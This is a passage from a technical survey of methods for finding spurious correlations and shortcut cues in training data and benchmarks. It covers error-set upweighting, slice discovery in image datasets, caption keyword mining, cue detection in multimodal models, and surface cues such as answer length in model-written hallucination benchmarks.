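3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example.
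4. Train a final model on the new set.

The final model therefore minimises

λ · (sum of losses in E) + (sum of losses outside E).

Training must stop early because a large network eventually fits nearly all its training examples, which would leave E almost empty. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues chose T = 60 and λ = 100. Their figures imply that E contained about 5.5% of the training images, so copies of these images made up about 85% of the final model's training data.

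### Amplifying the bias: Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues train two models side by side. The first uses a loss called generalized cross-entropy. If p is the model's probability for the correct label,

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q,

where q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, −log p. The gradient of GCE is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q, so examples with a low p have less influence on training.

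With two labels, the ordinary loss raises the model's output for the correct label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. An example with p = 0.1 therefore has nine times the effect of one with p = 0.9. Nam and colleagues multiply each effect by p^q with q = 0.7. The multipliers for these two examples are 0.20 and 0.93, which reduces the ratio to about 1.9. An example with p = 0.01 has less than half the effect of the one with p = 0.9. The model thus learns little from the examples it gets badly wrong, and its early reliance on the shortcut grows.

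The second model uses the ordinary loss, but multiplies each example's loss by a relative-difficulty weight. If L_B is the biased model's ordinary loss on the example and L_D is the second model's, the weight is

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D).

Here are three invented examples from early in training:

| Example | p, biased model | p, second model | L_B | L_D | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
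| Waterbird on land | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Landbird on land, labelled "waterbird" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

The waterbird on land gets about nine times the weight of the waterbird on water. If 5% of the examples were like the second row and the rest like the first, the conflicting examples would have about a third of the total weight.

Like AUM, this weight can fail to distinguish wrong labels from shortcut-conflicting examples, as the third row shows. According to *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), generalized cross-entropy was originally a remedy for wrong labels. The second model helps somewhat to separate the two cases, since it may learn to classify the waterbird on land correctly but should still not predict the wrong label. Even so, the mislabelled bird has six times the weight of the first example.

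The weight can also be unstable, so Nam and colleagues compute it from a moving average of each loss. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) argues that such stabilizing techniques distort the weights, and proposes a replacement that doesn't need them.

Nam and colleagues used Colored MNIST to test whether the amplifying loss was necessary. Each digit in this dataset has a usual colour, which 99% of the training images had. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, an ordinary model scored 50.3%. The full method scored 74.0%, but only 49.9% when its first model used the ordinary loss. That first model had partly learned the digits and correctly classified about half of the examples without the usual colour, so it could not flag them reliably. With the amplifying loss, the first model's accuracy on these examples was close to chance.

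### What the error sets contain

Liu and colleagues had group labels for their training sets, so they could check which examples *Just Train Twice* had flagged. They report how much more common each group was in the error set than in the training data. Since 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds and 95% of each type of bird are on the matching background, one can work out the approximate composition of the error set:

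| Group | Share of training data | Share of error set | Share of the group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 19% | 88% |
| Landbird on water | 3.9% | 27% | 38% |
| Waterbird on water | 21.9% | 52% | 13% |
| Landbird on land | 73.2% | 1% | 0.1% |

About 46% of the flagged images conflict with the shortcut, compared with 5% of the training data, which would help an auditor a great deal. But the flagged set misses about half of all conflicting images, mostly landbirds on water, and more than half of it is waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label.

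Liu and colleagues suggest that the model gets these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer label. The same happened on CelebA, where only 15% of portraits show blond hair. By the same arithmetic, about three quarters of the error set were blond women, for whom the link between gender and hair colour holds, and 9.4% were blond men, the group with the lowest accuracy.

The flags were even weaker on MultiNLI, where the suspected cue was a negation word in the hypothesis. The error set contained about 30% of the training data. Neutral pairs with a negation word, the worst group, made up 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1.0% of the training data. The flags still carried some information about the cue, since contradictions with a negation word were only a fifth as common in the error set as in the training data.

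On CivilComments, the error set reflected the label rather than the shortcut. For each of the eight identities, toxic comments mentioning it were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data. The first model had missed roughly 97% of these comments, so it must have predicted "non-toxic" almost every time. Harmless comments that mention an identity, which conflict with the shortcut, were less than a tenth as common in the error set as in the training data.

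Ravuru and Srivastava left *Just Train Twice* out of their comparison on CivilComments because their ordinary BERT model had an error rate of only about 3%, which they considered too low for retraining on upweighted errors to converge. Liu and colleagues' error set had contained about 11% of the training data, after they trained the first model for at most two epochs with a simpler optimiser than the final model's. A less accurate first model can therefore supply enough errors, but on this dataset those errors were mostly just the toxic comments.

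### Why a successful repair says little about the flags

*Just Train Twice* raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 57.4% to 69.3%, although whether it flagged a comment had almost nothing to do with identity. It gave extra weight to nearly all toxic comments, which amounts to balancing the labels. Liu and colleagues note that label balancing alone does about as well on this dataset as a method that uses group labels.

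Another test on Waterbirds used the true group labels to give extra weight to every shortcut-conflicting image and no others. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 86.7% for the impure error set. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered accuracy to 80.7%. These images are false alarms for an auditor looking for the shortcut, but they help the repair by offsetting the shortage of waterbirds.

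Results on BAR, Nam and colleagues' action-recognition dataset, raise a similar doubt. Crowd workers sorted its images so that the training set contained only typical pairs of action and place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test set contained the untypical ones. Apart from sorting mistakes, the training set contained no shortcut-conflicting images. Yet *Learning from Failure* raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. Nam and colleagues attribute the gain to extra training on relatively hard examples. They may be right, but the result means that the method can improve accuracy without flagging any conflicting examples.

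### Tuning with group labels

Neither method needs group labels for its training data, but both have settings to choose, such as when to stop or how strongly to amplify the bias. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They then repeated the choice using average accuracy, which requires no knowledge of the shortcut. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy on the test set:

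| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning from Failure* | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels, both methods did worse than an ordinary model tuned on the worst group, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Few labels are needed, however. *Just Train Twice* still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many.

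Labelling 119 images by group takes little work when the goal is to repair a known shortcut. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut can't label the groups, because they are defined by the feature the auditor is trying to find. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got good results when they stopped training the first model between 40 and 60 epochs, and worse results outside that range. An auditor without group labels could compare the error sets from several stopping times, but would have to look through the examples to judge which set was most informative.

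### Whether the shortcut is learned first

All the methods that don't start from a suspected cue depend on the shortcut being easier to learn than the core feature. Nam and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, where colour and digit are correlated, by swapping which of the two the model had to name. The correlation lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 50.3% when the task was to name the digit, but had almost no effect when the task was to name the colour, where accuracy stayed near 100%. When the correlation was harmful, the loss on shortcut-aligned examples quickly fell to nearly zero during training, while the loss on conflicting examples rose before it fell.

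*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* found the same asymmetry in medical images. A model trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned which source a scan came from, but a model trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of learning the patient's condition.

However, an easy feature isn't necessarily an artifact. Rodriguez-Alvarez (2026), in *Fairness is Not Flat*, trained a linear model to predict income from census data and flagged any feature whose weight was more than twice the average. Capital gains had a weight of 23.63, above the threshold of 8.71, and the paper calls this data leakage. But capital gains are a form of income, so it is reasonable for a model to use them to predict income.

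The shortcut may also not be much easier than the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, varied the difficulty of both using strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a function of some positions in the string and determines the label. The spurious feature is a simpler function of other positions and agrees with the label in, say, 90% of examples. They used two families of functions:

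- A parity function multiplies d positions together. Changing any one of them reverses the result, so a network gets little help from learning only some of them.
- A staircase function depends on whether x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … is negative. A network can learn the first term and build on it to learn the next.

When the spurious feature was a 4-position parity and the core feature was a 10-position parity, the network learned the spurious one completely before it began to learn the core one. With staircases, it learned parts of both at the same time. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases closer to real data because their learning curves look more like those from real data.

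They then measured how well *Just Train Twice* and a similar method, SPARE, could find the conflicting examples. They used the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples that are both flagged and conflicting, divided by the number that are flagged, conflicting or both. If a method flags 100 examples, 100 examples conflict with the shortcut, and 60 are in both sets, the score is 60/140, or 0.43. Qiu and colleagues computed the score after every epoch, so the best value is what a method could achieve with a perfectly chosen stopping time.

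Both methods worked well on parity data and on datasets such as Colored MNIST, where the shortcut is trivially easy. The best score stayed below 0.5 on two harder datasets. The first used staircases of 10 and 14 positions, and the second stacked two photographs, with cat or dog as the core feature and truck or car as the spurious one. Retraining on the best flags gave a worst-group accuracy of 42% on the first and 53% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. The flags were also poor on the real datasets that Qiu and colleagues tested.

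A score just under 0.5 is still far better than random flagging, and could be enough for an auditor who only needs to see a pattern. For comparison, the Waterbirds error set in the table above would score about 0.31. More seriously, a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core feature still slowed learning of the core one, so a shortcut can harm a model without producing a clean set of errors.

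### When the shortcut provably dominates

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that the premise holds in one setting. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two, so it depends on whether they differ. The third number agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. The network has two layers and trains by ordinary gradient descent on fresh batches of data.

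The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows, along with conditions on the learning rate, network width, initial weights and batch size. Training lasts about as long as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. At the end, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for a large constant C,

accuracy on aligned examples ≥ 1 − d^(−C), and accuracy on conflicting examples ≤ d^(−C).

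When d is large, the network is thus right on almost all aligned examples and wrong on almost all conflicting ones. The examples it gets wrong at that point would be almost exactly the conflicting ones.

The proof follows the network through two main phases. In the first, the weight on the third number grows exponentially because that number correlates with the label by itself. Neither of the first two numbers does, so the network's XOR component starts out growing much more slowly. Later, the network is so confident on the aligned examples that they contribute little to the gradient, which suppresses the growth of the XOR component.

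The condition on λ matters only in the second phase, when the shortcut's weight w changes at each step by roughly

η · w · [1 − λ − σ(m)],

where η is the learning rate, m is the average size of the network's margins and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns the margin into a probability. The weight stops growing when σ(m) = 1 − λ, which means that the network's confidence in the shortcut equals the shortcut's actual accuracy. If λ is 0.05, that confidence is 95%. With a very small λ, training ends before the weight reaches this point. With a larger, fixed λ, the weight can overshoot and shrink again, and in simulations the network then learned XOR.

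LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for a fixed λ, but they analyse a simplified version with one neuron. Once the shortcut's weight has settled, the XOR component grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) · log[(1 − λ)/λ].

This is 0.28 when 5% of the examples conflict with the shortcut and 0.09 when 1% do, so XOR takes about three times as long to catch up at 1%. The period in which an early-stopped model gives clean flags should therefore be longer when conflicting examples are rarer. But the analysis includes no wrong labels and covers only a shortcut that a network can read from a single number. It doesn't extend to pairs of features of similar difficulty, such as the staircases on which Qiu and colleagues found the flags were poor.

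## Finding spurious attributes in image datasets

Words in a text dataset can be counted directly as features, but an image dataset has no ready-made list of features to count. Counting how often the top left pixel is blue would not reveal that most waterbirds appear on water, because water varies in colour and position. An auditor therefore has to find and name an attribute, such as a water background, before testing whether it correlates with the label. Prediction depth can indicate that an image dataset contains an easy cue, but a person still has to identify it.

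Most methods look for spurious attributes among a trained model's mistakes, where images that conflict with a shortcut tend to be common. A slice is a subset of the data that shares a property and on which a model errs unusually often. Slice discovery is the search for slices whose shared property nobody has labelled.

### Embed, cluster, describe

The usual procedure has three steps. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, carry them out as follows:

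1. Embed each validation image with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP gives an image and a text similar numbers if they have similar meanings.
2. Cluster the images by their embedding, their correct label and the model's prediction.
3. Describe each cluster. Average its embeddings, subtract the average for its most common class, and find the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

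Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a cluster of waterbirds would probably be "waterbird". For tests on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, the candidate phrases came from the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

The second step uses a mixture model. It assumes that each image belongs to one of several slices, and that each slice has its own typical embedding, mix of labels and mix of predictions. For images i with embedding zᵢ, label yᵢ and prediction ŷᵢ, the algorithm chooses the slices Sⱼ that maximise

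Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.

The exponent γ controls how much the labels and predictions matter. Suppose two equally large slices contain only waterbirds, and the model misclassifies 20% of slice A and 80% of slice B as landbirds. A misclassified waterbird has an embedding that fits A five times as well as B. With γ = 1, the odds that the image belongs to A are 5 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 1.25 to 1. With γ = 10, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the odds are about 210,000 to 1 in favour of B. A high γ therefore favours slices with many errors, whose images may have little in common, while a low γ favours coherent slices, on which the model may perform well.

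### How the methods use errors

Two earlier methods, GEORGE and Spotlight, and a later one, FACTS, differ from Domino mainly in how errors affect the search:

| Method | Where it searches | How it uses errors |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Clusters within each class, in a compressed embedding | At most as one more number, the model's loss on the image |
| Spotlight | One region of the embedding space at a time | Looks for the region with the highest loss |
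| Domino | Clusters across all images | Models labels and predictions directly, which separates types of error |
| FACTS | Clusters within each class | Trains a biased model first, to make the errors clearer |

Eyuboglu and colleagues found that appending the loss to the embedding often failed, probably because the loss was only one number among many. Spotlight avoids this problem, but one of its regions can mix waterbirds mistaken for landbirds with landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, because both errors can have the same loss.

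Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *FACTS*, that a large model may memorise the few waterbirds on land, which then won't show up as errors. They also found that Domino did not work well when correlations were very strong. Their method therefore begins by training a model with heavy weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushes the model towards simple rules, with the same aim as early stopping.

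To set the penalty, they choose the value that gives the highest variance, within each class, in the probability of the correct label. If a model classifies by background alone, this probability might be near 1 for 95% of waterbirds and near 0 for the other 5%, giving a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A model that gets every waterbird right has a variance near zero. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when the probability is 1 for half of the class and 0 for the other half, so the rule could also favour a model that has merely failed to learn the task.

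Yenamandra and colleagues then cluster the images in each class by the biased model's predictions and the CLIP embeddings. They tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and a six-class dataset with 30 shortcut-conflicting slices. They report precision up to 35 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods, where precision is the share of a slice's top ten images that belong to the true slice.

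### Recovering planted slices

To compare methods, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case has a trained model and at least one known slice on which the model does badly. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

In 706 of these cases, the label is correlated with another attribute, which the classifier can use as a shortcut. In the rest, the slice is a rare subgroup or has many wrong labels. On the correlation slices in photographs, a baseline that only groups images by correct label and prediction beat Domino's mixture model. For example, the baseline puts all birdless photographs that the classifier labeled "bird" in one group. If the classifier uses the sky to detect birds, that group will consist largely of empty skies, so clustering can add little. On the other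 two types of slice in photographs, 64% of the mixture model's top ten images belonged to the planted slice, about twice the figure for the next-best method.

The planted correlations were also fairly weak, with coefficients between 0.2 and 0.8. At these values, two attributes that each appear in half of the images are both present or both absent in 60% to 90% of images, compared with 95% in Waterbirds.

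When Domino described the correlation slices planted in photographs, its first phrase was the slice's name or a synonym 41% of the time. The name was among its first ten phrases 55% of the time.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, wanted to know every slice on which a model fails, so they generated pictures of coloured shapes and trained models to detect squares. They planted between one and three slices per model by giving the training images in them wrong labels. They then ran a similar test with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The table gives the share of planted slices that each method found:

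| Method | Shapes | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' own method, clusters a two-dimensional version of the model's embedding together with the model's confidence. The results on photographs were much worse, even though the criterion for success was looser. All four methods found fewer slices when a model had more of them, often because they merged several slices into one. They were also less likely to find a slice that depended on the square's position, the kind of cue the star-and-moon network had learned.

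The models in this test fail because of wrong labels, not spurious cues, so a method can do well on it without being good at finding shortcuts. An auditor who finds a coherent slice with many errors therefore still has to check whether a spurious cue, a shortage of examples or wrong labels caused the errors.

The choice of embedding also limits what a method can find. Plumb and colleagues found that the performance of Domino and Barlow, which use embeddings from outside models, depended more on the type of feature that defined a slice than did the performance of methods that use the audited model's own embedding. CLIP was trained on images and text from the web, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that its biases could make errors on some underrepresented groups harder to find. Because CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, they trained new embeddings for them on scans paired with radiologists'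 reports.

With trained models and photographs, CLIP did no better than an embedding learned from images alone. Both beat the audited model's own embedding by nearly 15 points in precision, but on correlation slices CLIP's lead over the model's embedding was much smaller. A model that relies on a cue probably has to represent it, so the model's own embedding is a reasonable place to look for shortcuts.

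### What people conclude from a slice

A slice is useful only if a person can work out what it shows. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs from COCO and wrote down where the model seemed to fail, such as "broccoli on pizza". Some sets came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors.

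The researchers then collected new photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs matching the description, of 20 |
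|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's slices had a significantly higher share of correct descriptions than random errors did. The students found slices from both Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe, but this did not make their descriptions more accurate. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two methods' slices. Many earlier evaluations had treated such coherence as evidence that a slice was useful.

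Plumb and colleagues give an example of how a coherent slice can mislead. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the photographs of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors may return only the other 10%, and a viewer will conclude that the model always fails when people are present. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods are designed to return errors. A simple precaution is to test every description of a slice on images that the method did not select.

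The students also disagreed with one another. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. They gave three different descriptions for another 30% of these slices.

Even a correct description identifies only where a model fails, not why. All three students wrote "broccoli on pizza" for one slice of the data. The model might miss this broccoli because it expects a different background, or because the pieces are small or partly covered in cheese. To separate these explanations, someone would have to change the background and keep the broccoli the same.

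### Mining captions for keywords

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) introduce a method called Bias-to-Text in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. It uses a captioning model to describe the images of one class that a model misclassifies, then extracts up to 20 common keywords from the captions.

Some keywords, such as "bird", describe correctly classified images equally well. To filter these out, Kim and colleagues compute a score for each keyword a:

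score(a) = sim(a, wrong images) − sim(a, correct images).

Here sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword's CLIP embedding and those of the images. If "bamboo" had an average similarity of 0.2285 to the misclassified waterbirds and 0.2000 to the others, the difference would be 0.0285. The published scores seem to be multiplied by 100, since some exceed 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines. The score for "bamboo" would then be 2.85.

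In the Waterbirds dataset, the keywords for waterbirds included "bamboo", "forest" (with a score of 2.27) and "woods" (2.24), while "bird" scored −0.09. High-scoring keywords describe the exceptions to the shortcut that links bird type to background, so those for waterbirds name land backgrounds.

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the model's accuracy on the matching images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured accuracy by how well similarity to the keyword separates correct from wrong predictions, which is nearly what the score measures. The plain accuracy figures are more informative. Accuracy was 61.5% on waterbirds associated with "forest" and 75.6% on all waterbirds. For blond people in CelebA, it was 38.2% on images associated with "man" and 86.0% overall.

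The keywords also worked well for reducing a model's reliance on spurious attributes. Kim and colleagues grouped the training images by their similarity to the keywords and trained a model to do well on the worst-performing group. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.7%, compared with 89.9% for a model trained with the true group labels.

On larger datasets, the method suggested cues that nobody had planted. CLIP, used as a classifier on ImageNet, often mistook ants for bees when the caption mentioned a flower. A model trained on ImageNet failed to recognise wardrobes in photographs of poor households, and the captions of these photographs included the word "cave".

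But a high-scoring keyword doesn't always indicate a shortcut. "Bee" was a keyword for ImageNet pictures labelled "fly", but some of those pictures did show bees, so the labels were at fault rather than the model. An important keyword can also score low. "Player" scored 0.42 for blond people in CelebA, below the cut-off of 1.0 that Kim and colleagues used to choose keywords, although the model's accuracy on those images was only 27.8%.

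Captions leave out most of what an image contains. All five captioning models that Kim and colleagues compared found "forest" and "man", but only one found "rainforest". An attribute that no caption mentions can't become a keyword, so the method would probably miss a cue like the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays. Captioning models can also fail entirely on unfamiliar images. The one that Kim and colleagues normally used described a chest X-ray as a "broken nose".

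### Cues that affect multimodal language models

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text and can answer questions about them. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, look for cues that change such a model's answer to whether an object is in a picture. Their method doesn't begin with errors:

1. Ask GPT-4 for 32 things that often appear near the object, and remove any that are part of it or hard to detect.
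2. Run an object detector that accepts arbitrary names on a large set of images, and rank the images by its confidence that each cue is present.
3. Take the 50 or 100 images at each end of the ranking, and ask the model in three different wordings whether it sees the object.
4. Compute the gap in "yes" answers between the two ends, and report the cue with the largest gap.

If every image contains the object, the gap measures how much the cue helps recognition:

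gap = P(yes | object, cue) − P(yes | object, no cue).

If no image contains the object, the same calculation measures how much the cue increases false detections. Llama 3.2, for example, recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but only 83% of the time in unusual places such as warehouses. When no hydrant was present, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random images.

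The table gives averages over object types in COCO, in percent:

| Model | Object recognised, with cue | Object recognised, without cue | False sightings, with cue | False sightings, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

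Four of these models date from 2024. The fifth, Qwen3.5, came out in February 2026, but the tested version has only 9 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

Reporting only the largest gap exaggerates the effect. Suppose a model recognises an object 90% of the time whatever the surroundings. The gap between two random groups of 100 images then has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the largest of 20 independent gaps would average about 8. The recognition gaps on COCO range from about 10 to 20 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. Hosseini and colleagues report that they exceed a random baseline, but the true effects are probably smaller than the gaps in the table.

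The images at the two ends of a ranking may also differ in more than the cue. For example, a hydrant in a warehouse may be an unusual model or partly hidden. Hosseini and colleagues came closer to an intervention by deleting the parts of the input that showed the object. On COCO, three models still reported the object in 35% to 40% of the images with the strongest cues, compared with 15% to 16% of those without. The deletion leaves a gap unlike anything in normal images, which may explain why false positives were common even without the cue.

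Telling the models which cue to ignore did not reliably close the gaps. The cause may lie partly in how these systems process images, because simple classifiers trained on embeddings from one of the image-processing networks, without any language model, had an average recognition gap of about 6 points.

### Removing one patch at a time

Another recent method tests which parts of a single image a model uses. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that the network processes. A standard image gives 196 tokens. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, remove one token at a time and record how much the probability of the correct class falls. If that probability is ŷ with all the tokens and ŷ₋ₖ without token k, the token's influence is

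Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ.

Removing a token avoids a problem with painting over part of an image, since a model may react to the paint. Kang and colleagues then use the box that annotators drew around the object to compare influence outside and inside it:

maximum index = (largest Δₖ outside the box) / (largest Δₖ inside the box).

If the most influential token outside the box lowers the probability by 0.12 and the most influential one inside lowers it by 0.08, the index is 1.5. A value above 1 suggests that the model depends more on the surroundings than on the object. A second index uses averages instead of maxima.

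On ImageNet, the index was high for some images with watermarks, where the most influential tokens covered the watermark. The index also depended on the training method. Three transformers with the same design had average maximum indices of 0.64, 0.35 and 0.68 on images that all three classified correctly. The lowest was for DINO, which is pretrained on unlabeled images.

The classes with the highest values were mostly small objects, such as ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars. Kang and colleagues suggest that models rely on context when an object is too small to detect. But part of the effect is arithmetic. If an object fills one token, the index compares that token's influence with the largest influence among the other 195. In 195 of 196 cases, the index would be above 1 even if influence were spread at random. The surroundings can also be legitimate evidence, since a keyboard is a good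 reason to think the long key in the middle is a space bar.

The index can also miss cues that cover much of an image. If water fills 100 tokens, removing one leaves 99, and the prediction may hardly change even if the model relies entirely on the background. The word-deletion scan had the same weakness when a hypothesis contained two cues. Kang and colleagues have not tested the index against known spurious cues, but it seems better suited to small marks such as watermarks than to backgrounds such as those in Waterbirds.

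## Surface cues in truthfulness tests and model-written benchmarks

A program can find many cues in text without a search, by counting words or negations. In text written by a language model, these counts often differ sharply between labels. In one widely used test of truthfulness, a program can identify most of the false answers by their length.

### Why model-written items carry regular cues

SNLI's many writers shared only some of their writing habits. Benchmark builders who use a language model usually send the same prompt to the same model thousands of times, so any pattern in the model's output, including wording copied from the prompt, can recur throughout the dataset.

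Proebsting and Poliak measured this by training BERT to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, on human-written SNLI data and on three model-written versions. They also checked the labels of 300 pairs from each:

| Author of the hypotheses | Accuracy of BERT given only the hypothesis | Labels the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 | 91% | 89.7% |
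| GPT-4 | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's version had both the most accurate labels and the strongest cues. A simpler classifier that used only ten words was right more than 60% of the time on each model-written version. On the human-written data, such a classifier barely beat always guessing the most common label. The prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis contains the word "Someone", which Proebsting and Poliak counted 4,092 times in Llama 2's data, almost always in neutral hypotheses.

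GPT-4 also seems to use many of the same patterns as human writers, but more consistently. BERT trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on other human-written ones. GPT-4 may have seen SNLI during training, but its hypotheses shared few words with the human-written ones for the same captions.

In that experiment, each model wrote the hypotheses for all three labels. Cues can be even stronger when a model writes only the wrong answers and people write the correct ones, because any difference in style between the model and the people then predicts the label.

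*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements. The question-answering part uses 10,000 questions and correct answers from HotpotQA, an existing dataset. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question and chose the more plausible one. This selection could not remove a feature that both false answers shared.

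### The six-feature audit

Namjoo and colleagues audited 14 benchmarks with a classifier that sees only one part of each item, usually the answer. It uses six features:

- whether the text opens with a negation
- the number of negation words
- the rate of hedging words, such as "probably"
- the number of words
- the average word length
- the number of distinct words divided by the total

The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. Namjoo and colleagues test it by five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been the test set. They keep both answers to a question in the same part. Otherwise the classifier could be trained on one answer and tested on the other, which often has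 similar wording and always has the opposite label.

Their main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three incorrect ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

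AUC is more informative than accuracy when the labels are unbalanced. In OpenBookQA, a science test with one correct option in four, the classifier classified 75% of the options correctly, but marking every option as incorrect would give the same accuracy. Its AUC was only 0.542.

### Results by dataset

The table gives the AUC for eight of the benchmarks, along with who wrote the text:

| Dataset | Author of the true or entailed texts | Author of the false or contradictory texts | AUC |
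|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | People | ChatGPT | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | People | Qwen2.5 | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | People | People | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | People | People | 0.641 |
| SNLI | People | People | 0.591 |
| SelfCheckGPT | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 0.580 |
| FEVER | People | People | 0.578 |
| PIQA | People | People | 0.509 |

The two datasets in which a model wrote only the false examples have the highest AUCs. In SelfCheckGPT, where one model wrote both the accurate and the inaccurate sentences, the AUC is close to those for SNLI and FEVER. Three datasets involving models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that using different authors for true and false examples does more harm than using a model.

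HaluEval's cue is almost entirely the greater length of its false answers, which *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had already documented. Removing the features for length and word variety lowers the AUC from 0.973 to 0.544. The difference in length comes partly from the prompt, which allowed the false answer to be about five words longer than the correct one. ChatGPT's false answers were almost nine words longer on average.

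The six-feature classifier labels 94.4% of HaluEval's answers correctly, compared with 62.6% for ChatGPT in the original tests by Li and colleagues. ChatGPT had not trained on the labels, so it could not learn from them that long answers were usually false. The cue is therefore more likely to inflate the scores of hallucination detectors trained on HaluEval's labels than those of a chatbot that only answers the questions.

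Asking the model to match the length of the correct answer may not remove length as a cue. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *MedHallu* by pairing answers from PubMedQA, a medical dataset, with false answers written by Qwen2.5. They report that each false answer was within 10% of the length of its correct counterpart. But Namjoo and colleagues found that word count alone distinguished correct from false answers with an AUC of 0.710. Even if every false answer were 10% longer, and lengths typically varied by a third from question to question, the AUC would be only about 0.58, so Qwen2.5 probably often missed the limit. Adding the other features raised the AUC to 0.821, so MedHallu has cues besides length.

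A low AUC is weaker evidence about surface cues than a high one. SNLI's AUC is only 0.591, although BERT can choose the correct label out of three 72% of the time from the hypothesis alone. The six features include negation but not words like "sleeping" or "outdoors", which are among SNLI's strongest cues.

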